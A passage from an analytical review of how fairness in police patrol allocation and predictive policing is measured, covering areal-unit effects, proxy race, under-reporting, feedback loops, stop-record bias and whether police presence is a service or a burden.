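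When fairness is measured by area, the result can change with the size of the areas (the scale effect) or with where their boundaries fall (the zonal effect). Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, warn that a system may look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. A department could choose the boundaries that make it look best, much as politicians gerrymander electoral districts.

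Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, illustrate the problem with 52 people, 28 of whom receive an unfavourable decision. In one small cluster, the rate is 90 per cent. Dividing the map in half hides the cluster, because the half that contains it has a rate of 57 per cent, close to the overall 54 per cent. Dividing the map into four strips exposes the cluster if the strips run in one direction but not the other.

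Auditors have responded by testing many regions at once. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) scans a map for the region whose outcomes differ most convincingly from those elsewhere. It then randomly reassigns outcomes many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. This protects against a convenient choice of boundaries much better than a single map does.

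The researchers tried the method on a model that classified crimes in Los Angeles as serious or not. The model correctly identified 58 per cent of serious crimes across the city, but only 51 per cent of the nearly 3,000 in one part of Hollywood. Its inputs included each victim's age, sex and descent, but the researchers did not compare its accuracy between victims of different descent. The audit therefore identified a disadvantaged place but could not show whether any ethnic group was at a disadvantage.

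Saxena and colleagues criticise studies of spatial fairness because researchers usually justify them by the correlation between location and race, but rarely check whether reducing a gap between places also reduces one between racial groups. The first example shows why it may not, since a department could bring every area's average to 10 minutes and still leave B waiting 3.2 minutes longer.

### People who are present but live elsewhere

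Weighting by residents causes another error, because the people who call from an area or meet police there often live elsewhere. Suppose police take an average of 8 minutes to respond in North and 12 in South, they treat everyone alike within each area, and each area's residents are half group A and half group B. A resident-weighted measure gives both groups an average wait of 10 minutes. But if many B residents of both areas work in South, three-quarters of B's calls might come from South and three-quarters of A's from North. A would then wait an average of 9 minutes and B 11.

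In this case treatment within each area is equal, but the measure still fails because it uses the wrong weights. Madrid's flea market caused the same problem with patrol time.

Lettich and colleagues describe each person by an activity space, the set of places where that person regularly stops, and take into account how often and for how long the person stops at each. They look for combinations of places whose visitors receive different decisions from everyone else. In their example, a lender approves 40 per cent of people whose weekly routine includes a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, compared with 60 per cent of other applicants. A comparison of home addresses could miss that gap if those people live all over the city.

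Tracking where people go solves only part of the problem for police. It requires far more intrusive data than asking a caller's race, and two people with identical routines may still be of different races. An incident record accounts for visitors more simply because it describes the person who called or the person the officer stopped.

### Race and income together

Recording only one attribute can also hide a disparity. Suppose police answer 260 calls from four groups:

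| Callers | Calls | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income Black | 20 | 14 |
| Higher-income Black | 40 | 8 |
| Low-income white | 40 | 8 |
| Higher-income white | 160 | 10.5 |

Low-income Black callers wait an average of six minutes longer than both low-income white callers and higher-income Black callers. A department that checked race and income separately would miss this disparity, because Black and white callers both wait an average of 10 minutes, as do low-income and higher-income callers.

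Area data are especially weak for studying race and income together. If 30 per cent of an area's residents are Black and 40 per cent have low incomes, the share who are both could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters* notes that aggregate data usually come as separate totals like these. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation* lists estimating outcomes by race, income and education together as a remaining challenge.

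An area's income also cannot stand in for its residents' race, or the reverse. Saxena and colleagues cite research in which African American families earning at least $100,000 a year tended to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of white families earning $30,000 or less. Comparing poor areas with rich ones would count many of these African American families as poor despite their high incomes.

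### Too few incidents to compare

The more precisely a department describes its incidents, the fewer it has of each kind. South Fulton's 69,170 calls in a year fell into more than 600 categories, so the average category had about 115 calls. Dividing those among seven beats leaves about 16 per beat, and dividing them again among four combinations of race and income leaves about four in each group.

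Four calls from each group are far too few to compare response times reliably. In the Atlanta simulation by Repasky and colleagues, response times under the policy that imitated officers' recorded movements had a standard deviation of 5.6 minutes. With that much variation and four calls per group, the difference between two groups' average response times has a margin of error of about eight minutes. Reducing it to one minute takes roughly 240 calls from each group. A department that made hundreds of comparisons with so few calls would also find some large gaps by chance.

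This is a good argument against publishing a separate figure for every kind of incident in every beat, but a weaker one against measuring by incident at all, because a department can combine the gaps from all its areas. If South Fulton knew the race of a random tenth of its callers, split evenly between two groups, the margin of error for the citywide gap would be about 16 seconds. When different kinds of calls are combined, however, a gap in burglary calls may cancel an opposite one in domestic violence calls. Grouping calls by priority would be a reasonable compromise.

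Area measures have the same weakness when the areas are small. Sacharidis and colleagues tested an earlier fairness score on two artificial maps. One was fair by design, and on the other, favourable outcomes were twice as likely in one half as in the other. The fair map was scored as less fair because some of its cells had so few cases that chance made them look extreme. On real mortgage data, the same score flagged a part of Iowa with only five applications, all refused by the lender.

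### Missing race and income

A more serious objection is that most call records omit the attributes this approach needs. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that when labels such as race are missing for some people, auditors cannot tell who benefited from a change or who was harmed.

Analysts sometimes infer race instead. The best-known method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a caller with that name lives in an area that contains 0.2 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.05 per cent of its white population. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live there, so the method gives a probability of 80 per cent that the caller is Black.

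Even a fairly accurate guess at race can badly distort a comparison. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that when analysts treat inferred race as true race, each group's estimate becomes a mixture of several groups' outcomes. In the first example, suppose 20 per cent of the callers labelled A are really B, 20 per cent of those labelled B are really A, and the errors are unrelated to waiting times. The labelled groups would average 9.04 and 10.96 minutes, so the gap would appear to be 1.9 minutes instead of 3.2.

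If the analyst used location alone and labelled everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B, the labels would again be 80 per cent accurate, but the gap would now be zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a proxy is good enough, because it also matters whether the proxy's mistakes are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues found such a relationship when they analysed car insurance prices in North Carolina and compared inferred race with the race voters reported for themselves. The errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of zip codes, and could make disparities look either smaller or larger than they were.

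Inferring callers' race therefore brings back part of the problem that incident-level measurement is supposed to solve. It also requires a name and home address, which a caller may not give. A department would do better to learn the race of a random sample of callers than to guess it for all of them.

### Whether smaller areas would be enough

Supporters of area measures can reply that the problem comes from using large areas. As areas shrink, more of them contain only one group, and the disparity within areas shrinks too. The Markup's block-by-block check of PredPol's predictions gives this reply some support.

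Comparing streets will reveal the whole gap if A's and B's callers live on separate streets, but no comparison of areas can separate callers who live in the same apartment buildings. Smaller areas also do not solve the problem of visitors, and may worsen it, because a single shop or bus station can account for most of a block's calls.

Small areas also have few calls. South Fulton's 1,187 squares averaged 58 calls each over the year. If waits there varied as much as in the Atlanta simulation, the average wait in a typical square would have a margin of error of about a minute and a half.

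Lettich and colleagues measured this trade-off on thousands of artificial datasets in which they had made a model treat visitors to certain places unfairly. Squares 400 to 800 metres wide were generally best for detecting unfairness, and larger squares also tended to find more of the people affected. Squares of 50 to 200 metres located the unfairness more precisely, in that a larger share of the people they flagged had been treated unfairly. Using all the sizes together improved detection but wrongly flagged many people. At the middle of the five levels of unfairness tested, it detected the problem in 99.8 per cent of datasets and found 93 per cent of the people affected, but only 19 per cent of the people it flagged had been treated unfairly.

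If a department cannot record race or income, it can measure fairness better with small areas than with large ones, particularly where neighbouring streets differ sharply in who lives there. Small areas are a poor substitute for incident-level data in mixed neighbourhoods, where the disparity within each area can be largest.

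## The case that police records cannot show who is treated fairly

Every measure so far starts from police records of crimes, calls or stops. These records depend on where officers go, whom they decide to question and who is willing to contact them. If any of these differs by race or income, an allocation can look fair in the records and still be unfair.

Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries a month. Residents of the first report half of them and residents of the second report a quarter, so police record 50 and 25. A department that allocates patrols by recorded burglaries gives the first area two-thirds of its patrols. Relative to actual burglaries, the first area gets a third more than its proportional share and the second gets a third less. The records alone would not show this disparity, because each area's share of patrols matches its share of recorded burglaries.

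### How a crime becomes a record

A crime enters police data only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and police then record it. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80 per cent of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent from police on the scene. The rest come from sources such as alarm systems, offenders and other officials.

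Social differences can affect whether people report a crime and whether police accept the report. The same paper cites research in Kensington which found that police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Police data would therefore undercount crimes against white working-class residents and people in racially mixed communities.

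Recorded crime can also rise because policing has improved. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies in Bolivia, counts crimes and reports separately because people who trust the police more may report more crimes, even if they aren't victimized more often. A department that looked only at its records might mistake a successful reform for an increase in crime.

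### Drug records in Oakland

The problem is easiest to see with drug offences, because police discover most of them themselves. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared Oakland's police records with an independent estimate of drug use. They created a set of artificial residents that matched the city's demographics (a synthetic population), then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a map.

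Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. But estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

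A further simulation assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would occur in the places it had already targeted. This is a feedback loop, in which patrols produce crime records that attract more patrols. Lum says in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* that nothing was wrong with the algorithm, which had learned the patterns in its data.

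The Markup notes that the Oakland study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and PredPol says it advises against forecasting drug offences. Another objection is that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. The distinction between crime reports and arrests probably matters little for drug offences.

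The survey is a weaker part of Lum and Isaac's evidence, because they applied national patterns of drug use to one city and some people presumably lie about drugs even to health researchers. Lum and Isaac answer that people have much more reason to hide drug use from the police. Their estimates also place drug users at home, while police make arrests wherever they find people. Open drug dealing might attract people from across the city to a few streets, which could explain part of the difference between the maps, but the dealing would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap.

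### Why patrols can run away to one area

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. Each day, a department draws a ball from an urn and sends its only officer to neighbourhood A if the ball is red or neighbourhood B if it is black. It returns the ball, and if the officer discovers a crime, it adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls is the department's current estimate of A's share of crime. Ideally, each neighbourhood's share of patrols would settle at its true share of crime.

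Suppose a visit discovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. A should get 47.6 per cent of patrols and B 52.4 per cent. If *x* is the current share of red balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the discovery rates, A's expected share of the new balls is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

When the urn is evenly divided, A gets the correct 47.6 per cent of new balls. But once A's share of the whole urn falls to 47.6 per cent, the officer visits A less often, and A's share of new balls drops to 45.2 per cent. Each visit to B finds more crime than a visit to A, and B's earlier crimes bring more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

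If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols between them depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one starting ball of each colour, the split is equally likely to fall anywhere from all patrols in A to all patrols in B, and the department never learns that the crime rates are equal.

The runaway can take a very long time. Leaving chance aside, B's number of balls grows as A's number to the power of 1.1, so the ratio of B's to A's grows only as A's number to the power of 0.1. If the two start equal, A's number must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B has nine times as many balls. The runaway is much faster if crime rates differ more or if old records expire, as they do in most forecasting systems.

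Ensign and colleagues tested a version of the urn model in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. They used Lum and Isaac's data for two pairs of Oakland areas. In one pair, police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the first area and 7 in the second, although the survey estimates put drug use in the first at only 1.6 times that in the second. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the first area in both pairs. A share proportional to estimated drug use would have been 61 per cent of patrols in this pair and 57 per cent in the other.

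### Why crime reports only dampen the loop

Residents can report crimes wherever the officer is, so reports pull the estimate back towards the truth. Let $w_d$ be the weight of discovered crimes in the data and $w_r$ the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. If reports follow the true crime rates, patrols settle where

$$x = \frac{\lambda_A\,(w_d\,x + w_r)}{\lambda_A\,(w_d\,x + w_r) + \lambda_B\,\bigl(w_d\,(1-x) + w_r\bigr)}$$

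The table shows the solution for two pairs of crime rates. The last column gives discoveries a weight of 6 per cent, roughly the share of reported crimes that come from police on the scene.

| Crime rates in A and B | B's correct share | Discoveries only | Discoveries 50% of weight | Discoveries 6% of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 82.3% | 75.6% |

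Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports cannot remove the error entirely, and they found that PredPol's algorithm seemed to remain vulnerable to feedback even with many reported crimes. In the urn model, however, the error is tiny when crimes discovered by police have little weight. This suggests that feedback is a serious danger for drug offences and a much smaller one for burglary, provided that residents of both areas report crime equally often.

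### Discounting what patrols find

The proposed correction offsets the extra discoveries that come from patrolling an area more often. If the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on the rest, nine times as many discoveries would be expected in A as in B even if both areas had the same crime rate. The department therefore discards each discovery with a probability equal to the chance that it would have patrolled that area, which is 90 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B.

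A then contributes a tenth of the discoveries made on nine-tenths of days, and B contributes nine-tenths of the discoveries made on a tenth of days. Multiplying the fractions gives 9 per cent for both, so any remaining difference reflects the crime rates. A department could instead keep every discovery but give less weight to those from patrols that were more likely to happen. Survey researchers use similar weights when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. The department should not reduce the weight of reported crimes, because they did not depend on the patrol.

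The correction worked fairly well in Ensign and colleagues' simulations. They retrained PredPol's algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of data and repeated a one-year simulation 300 times. Without the correction, the algorithm's forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right split. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right split.

Because the method only filters the data, a police force could use it without changing its forecasting software. But the force would have to know how likely it was to patrol each place, which is hard when many officers choose their own routes. The method also cannot recover crimes in places police never go. Ensign and colleagues warn that the method may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow true crime rates.

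### When some victims report less

A forecast based only on victims' reports can still be misleading. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) demonstrated this with a simulation of Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 per cent in the district of Usaquén to 33 per cent in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

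Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match each district's survey results, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They fitted one self-exciting point process to all the crimes and another to the reported ones. Every day, each model selected 50 kilometre-wide squares as hot spots.

The model that used all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model that used only reported crimes gave Usaquén 20 per cent of the hot spots it should have had. It gave Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, 126 per cent of the right number. Among the squares selected, the one with the least crime in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe had, on average, 2.7 times as much actual crime as the one with the least in Kennedy. A much simpler forecast, which averaged each square's past crimes, made similar errors, so the data were the main cause.

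These errors did not come from a feedback loop, because the simulation left out any effect of patrols on crime or records. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a loop by assuming that police would discover 80 to 100 per cent of crimes in hot spots and 20 to 50 per cent elsewhere. Its measure of unequal policing between districts rose from an average of 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end. The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation in how much inequality grew, and the rate inside them about 5 per cent. Sending some patrols outside predicted hot spots might therefore reduce the inequality, although police tended to discover fewer crimes in the fairer settings. *FairSense* did not check its simulation against a real city.

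### Correcting for missing reports

Dividing each forecast by the local reporting rate only partly corrects for unreported crime. When Akpinar and colleagues did this with the exact rates for each district, the number of hot spots in most districts was close to correct, but the model still often selected the wrong squares within those districts.

A districtwide reporting rate cannot show which crimes are missing from police records. In Usaquén, where the rate is 13 per cent, a square with ten crimes would produce 1.3 reports on average. If each victim decides independently whether to report, there is a 25 per cent chance that the square produces no reports, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives an estimate of zero crimes. A neighbouring square with one crime and one report would appear to have about eight crimes.

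A survey would have to be enormous to correct the police records for each square. Estimating a reporting rate to within 10 percentage points requires interviewing about 70 victims. At Bogotá's rates of victimization, finding that many in every square would take nearly half a million interviews. The survey would also have to ask where crimes happened, whereas most surveys ask only where victims live.

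*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that compares an area's pattern of crime reports with the patterns in similar areas. An unusual pattern gives auditors a reason to investigate, but it does not estimate how much crime went unreported. If under-reporting is equally severe in all the similar areas, the check will not flag any of them.

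### Which groups lose from under-reporting

In Bogotá, reporting did not consistently rise or fall with income. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, had the lowest reporting rate. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, was also below average at 17 per cent. The districts that would get too many patrols ranged from middle class to poor. The researchers had no data on race.

American evidence on how race affects crime reporting is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite one study in which 44 per cent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims were reported to the police, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other combinations. Another found that people in Milwaukee, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after the public learned of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Recorded crime could therefore exaggerate violence in Black neighbourhoods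 in one city and understate it in another.

A force that used Oakland's records to assign patrols would send too many to minority neighbourhoods, but residents who distrust the police and stop calling may get too few. Reducing patrols in every high-crime minority area to correct for biased data would make that shortage worse.

### What arrests leave out

Arrest records also depend on where police put their effort. Researchers in Chicago trained a forecasting model on the city's records of violent crime, property crime and arrests, then simulated a rise in crime. The model predicted more arrests in wealthier neighbourhoods and fewer in disadvantaged ones. The researchers found similar patterns in other large American cities and suggest that when crime rises, police with limited resources prioritise wealthier areas.

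An audit that counted only arrests would miss this, because a drop in arrests might look like lighter policing or less crime. But the experiment took place in a model, so it does not prove that police withdrew officers from poorer areas. Crimes there might instead have become harder to solve, or witnesses less willing to help.

In about nine of ten comparisons, the model gave a higher risk to a place and time with a recorded crime than to one without. But as with COMPAS scores, testing forecasts against possibly biased records cannot show that the records are fair.

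### Why stop records can hide discrimination

Incident-level measures avoid many problems of comparing areas but have a similar weakness. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out that police records contain no information on people whom officers saw but did not stop. If officers discriminate when deciding whom to stop, the people in the records are not comparable across races.

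Suppose officers see 200 white people and 200 Black people. In each group, 100 behave in a way that would lead any officer to stop them, and the other 100 do nothing unusual. The officers stop all 200 Black people, but only the 100 white people who behave that way.

| Stops | White people stopped | Force used | Black people stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour any officer would stop | 100 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
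| Nothing unusual | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| All recorded stops | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |

In comparable situations, police were 50 per cent more likely to use force against Black people than white people, and of the people officers saw, they used force against twice as many Black people as white people. An analyst looking at the totals would find no disparity, because police used force in 20 per cent of stops for both races. The needless stops of Black people involved less force, which lowered the average for Black people and hid the disparity.

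An analyst could limit the comparison to the first kind of stop, but would have to rely on what officers wrote about each person's behaviour. Knox and colleagues instead calculate the range of answers consistent with the records. In the example, if the analyst knew that half the stops of Black people were discriminatory, anywhere from 0 to 40 of the 40 uses of force could have happened in the other half. The rate of force in those comparable stops would be between 0 and 40 per cent, which is too wide a range to show which race police treated worse.

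The calculation also needs an estimate of how many stops were discriminatory, which has to come from a separate analysis. Knox and colleagues later published a *Corrigendum* about the estimates they had used. They have also defended their wider argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, which includes a proof about subset ignorability, one condition for relying on stop records alone. The condition can hold only if the error from officers choosing whom to stop exactly cancels the error from relevant facts missing from the analysis.

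Call records have a similar gap, because they leave out people who needed help and did not call. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 urgent and 50 minor incidents. Police would take 8 minutes to reach an urgent incident in group A and 16 to reach a minor one, compared with 9 and 20 minutes in group B. A's members call every time and wait 12 minutes on average. B's members have learned to expect slow service and call only about urgent incidents, so their average wait is 9 minutes. In the records, police appear to serve B faster. Comparing only urgent calls would correct this error, but the 50 minor incidents that B's members did not report would still be missing.

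### Feedback over 300 days in Baltimore

The Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues tests how feedback affects different forecasting methods. It used 207,447 crime records to compare PredPol's method with kernel density estimation, using either one month or one year of history. The researchers simulated 300 days in eight settings, 20 times each. The settings varied in the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assaults) and the data (only crimes that officers detected, or those plus reports of a random 40 per cent of crimes).

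One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, two together had a 75 per cent chance, and so on. The crimes officers detected went into the data for the next day's forecast. Accuracy was the share of all crimes that officers detected.

PredPol's method had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It was usually the fairest too, but its distribution of police between neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight. With kernel density estimation using a year of history, the distribution became more unequal in only three. That method was also the most accurate in six settings by the last day, so a short trial might favour a system that would later do worse.

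The choice of which crimes to forecast can change which group gets the extra patrols. When PredPol's method used only aggravated assaults, feedback drew police towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings, but when it used all crimes, police usually moved towards White neighbourhoods. The city's highest-crime neighbourhoods included more White ones when the researchers counted all crimes than when they counted only assaults. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more policing on average in most simulations.

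These results describe neighbourhoods, each labelled by its largest racial group, rather than people. Downtown counted as White and often received a larger share of police than of crime, but many of the people officers stop there may be visitors of other races.

### Two fairness measures with different winners

Semsar and colleagues measured inequality between neighbourhoods with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every neighbourhood gets the same and approaches 1 when one gets everything. They measured the racial gap by comparing the averages for Black and White neighbourhoods. Kernel density estimation with a year of history usually had the largest racial gap in police shares, and in seven of the eight settings it also had the largest gap in police relative to crime. Yet inequality between neighbourhoods was always lower with a year of history than with one month.

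Across all methods and settings, police detected more crimes when a method spread them more evenly between neighbourhoods. The correlation between accuracy and the Gini coefficient for police numbers was −0.98. The correlation between accuracy and the racial gap was only −0.13 for police shares and −0.25 for police relative to crime. A city that chose a more accurate method could reasonably expect a more even spread of police between neighbourhoods, but not a smaller racial gap.

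The simulation's design explains part of the first correlation. Settings with 400 officers had both more detection and a more even spread than those with 40. Spreading officers out also increases detection under the simulation's rule, because the first officer in a neighbourhood detects half its crimes and the second detects only another quarter. Among settings with the same number of officers, the correlation was still −0.86 on average.

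Spreading police more evenly did not reliably improve racial fairness either. With a year of historical data, kernel density estimation made neighbourhoods more unequal in three settings but widened the racial gap in police relative to crime in six. This is direct evidence that a location-based equity measure can miss a racial disparity, even one measured crudely by giving whole neighbourhoods a racial label.

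The Baltimore results do not show how biased the city's records are. The researchers treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumed the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood. They also assumed that police presence did not reduce crime. Changing the reporting rate to 20 or 60 per cent left the methods' average rankings mostly the same, but the researchers did not test rates that differed between neighbourhoods, as Bogotá's do.

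### How much bias would change the conclusion

Defenders of forecasting reply that small errors in the records may not matter much. Semsar and colleagues describe a test by Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, that removed or added between 2 and 20 per cent of crimes to imitate officers who misclassify offences. Removing crimes noticeably affected the model only when the bias was large, while adding them did so from about 10 per cent. These results are reassuring about occasional misclassification, but less so about Bogotá, where victims in some districts reported crimes more than twice as often as those in others.

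For violent crime, Wheeler may well be right that unbiased data would still concentrate patrols in minority neighbourhoods, in which case correcting the records would not by itself equalise patrol. But a department that justifies unequal patrol by unequal need still has to know how unequal the need is. If one area has twice the recorded crime of another only because its residents report twice as often, its need is no greater and does not justify more patrol.

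An officer's arrival time does not depend on how much crime neighbours report, so call records can show whether police responded more slowly to some callers than to others with equally urgent calls. Satellite tracking of patrol cars can also show where officers spent their time. The objection is strongest against measures that divide the amount of policing by the amount of crime, and against comparisons of people whom police chose to stop.

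Analysts can still calculate how much reporting rates would have to differ to overturn a result. Patrol per actual crime equals patrol per recorded crime multiplied by the reporting rate. If one area gets 1.5 times as much patrol per recorded crime as another, its advantage disappears only if its victims report crimes at two-thirds of the other area's rate or less. In Bogotá, the highest district reporting rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. An analyst who knew only that range would need to see patrol per recorded crime differ by more than a factor of 2.5 between two districts to be sure which got more patrol per actual crime.

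## Whether police presence is a service or a burden

An analyst who knew exactly how much patrol each district got per actual crime would still have to decide whether a large share is good or bad for residents. A group that gets more patrol is better off if patrol is a service, but worse off if patrol mostly brings stops and arrests, in which case a fairer plan would send some of the officers elsewhere. Published models make different assumptions about this, usually without justification.

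### Opposite signs in published models

Wheeler treats police contact as a harm. His program caps the minority share of stops, so a plan can break the limit by sending too many officers to minority areas but never by sending too few. In their 2021 Madrid model, Liberatore and colleagues instead maximize police time for the group furthest below its share, partly "to avoid social abandonment and victimization from crime". Yet they warn in their introduction that a heavier police presence leads to more stops and arrests of minorities and makes them feel pressured.

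The two rules agree when a minority gets more than its share of patrol. Patrol time is limited, so the Madrid model has to move some away from the minority to raise another group's score. The rules disagree when the minority gets less than its share. Suppose a minority makes up 30 per cent of residents but gets 20 per cent of patrol time, and stops are proportional to patrol time. Its score in the Madrid model is 0.67, so the model favours plans that send it more officers. A 30 per cent cap on its share of stops is already met, so Wheeler's program would keep the minority's share the same, or reduce it if that covered more crime.

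The Indianapolis penalty designed by Mohler and colleagues squares the difference in patrol between groups, so too much patrol and too little count as equally unfair. This avoids the need to decide whether patrol is a service or a burden, but it would reduce patrol in a minority area even if the residents wanted more.

### What an additional officer changes

*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of adding officers in 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018. A simple comparison would be misleading because cities may hire when crime is rising, and because errors in the official counts of officers hide part of the effect of adding them. The study therefore uses two methods. The first compares the FBI's count of officers with a separate Census Bureau count and relies on changes that appear in both. The second uses federal hiring grants,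 assuming that their timing was unrelated to crime trends after adjusting for other differences between cities. The grants address both problems but give less precise estimates and cover only 1990 to 2018.

The table shows the yearly change for each additional officer. Figures in brackets are per 100,000 residents of the group.

| Outcome | Black, two counts | White, two counts | Black, grants | White, grants |
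|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide victims | −0.026 (−0.006) | −0.016 (−0.002) | −0.050 (−0.012) | −0.044 (−0.008) |
| Arrests for serious crimes | −0.68 (−0.21) | −0.45 (−0.05) | −1.14 (−0.39) | −0.55 (−0.06) |
| Low-level arrests | +2.15 (+0.66) | +5.03 (+0.55) | +8.17 (+2.80) | +14.01 (+1.66) |

By these estimates, hiring 10 to 17 officers prevents one homicide a year, and the per capita benefit is larger for Black residents than for white residents. Each officer also prevents 18 to 24 serious crimes. Arrests for those crimes fall too, so officers seem to prevent crime mainly by deterring people rather than by locking them up.

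The burden appears in low-level arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct, liquor violations and drug possession. Each officer adds 7 to 22 such arrests a year. Liquor and drug possession arrests rise 2.5 to 3 times as much per Black resident as per white resident, a statistically significant difference, but the racial difference for low-level arrests as a whole is not significant. The true gap may be wider, because the arrest data classify most Hispanic people as white.

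Dividing the figures gives roughly 83 to 163 more low-level arrests of Black residents for each homicide prevented among them. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that preventing one homicide also brings 7 to 10 uses of force by police, four or five of them against Black people, assuming that 2.5 per cent of arrests involve force. At that rate, low-level arrests alone would produce only three to five uses of force, so the estimate presumably includes other arrests.

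This trade-off may be worse in some cities. In the 2020 working paper, Chalfin and colleagues reported that cities with large Black populations benefited less from hiring police. The University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed* reports that hiring in those cities also disproportionately increased low-level arrests. This finding deserves less weight than the rest because the published abstract omits it.

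Some evidence points to benefits beyond safety. *More COPS, Higher Turnout?* (2025), which also uses federal hiring grants, found that additional officers raised turnout among Black voters. Earlier research had suggested that fewer police would raise turnout by reducing surveillance and harassment.

These studies examine the size of a police force, not where its officers patrol. City totals cannot show whether the neighbourhoods that became safer were the ones where police made the extra arrests. The trade-off between safety and arrests also varies, since officers in the Pittsburgh trial reduced violence while making almost no arrests.

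### Many stops and slow service in the same district

In *The Police as Place-Consolidators*, Gordon describes a department whose officers imposed the burden of policing on a place while neglecting to serve it. She calls the city River City, a pseudonym. She went on 75 ride-alongs over 13 months, interviewed 37 decision makers and community representatives, and analysed call records.

River City's old district boundaries gave each district a similar number of calls, but they cut through neighbourhoods and hot spots. A new police chief redrew them to keep neighbourhoods with similar problems together, and the new lines followed the city's racial divide. District A was more than 80 per cent white and included the downtown. District B was more than 75 per cent Black and included some of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. The two districts had roughly the same number of residents.

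| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 74 | 138 |
| Traffic stops per 100 drivers | 31 | 71 |
| Pedestrian stops per 100 residents | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Calls involving a threat to life | 10% | about 33% |
| Minutes per shift at the scene of calls | 160 | 250 |

Comparing officers per resident would make District B look much better served than District A, even though District B had more than twice as many calls and 16 of its officers worked in special units that spent most of their shifts making stops. Without those 16, it had 122 officers, only about two-thirds more than District A. The gap in pedestrian stops may also be wider than it looks, because District A's figure probably includes people from elsewhere who were visiting its bars and restaurants.

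After the change, police responded slightly more slowly to less urgent calls in District B and more quickly in District A. Gordon does not show that emergency response was slower. Officers in District B told her that they had to hurry through minor calls because others were always waiting, and some said that residents did not deserve better. The chief said publicly that he would accept slightly slower responses in return for less crime. Violent crime fell by 25 per cent in the first four years of his strategy, but by 2015 it was slightly above its level when he started.

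At community meetings, District B's residents often asked for what District A already had, such as visible patrols and more beat officers. They wanted police nearby but objected to how officers spent their time. Modeling all police contact as a harm would have moved officers out of the district, and modeling it all as a service would have counted the special units' stops as a benefit.

Gordon cautions that River City is a single case and that its chief was unusually committed to stops. Her book, *Policing the Racial Divide* (2022), places the city in a longer pattern of over-policing and under-protection in Black communities.

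### What residents want

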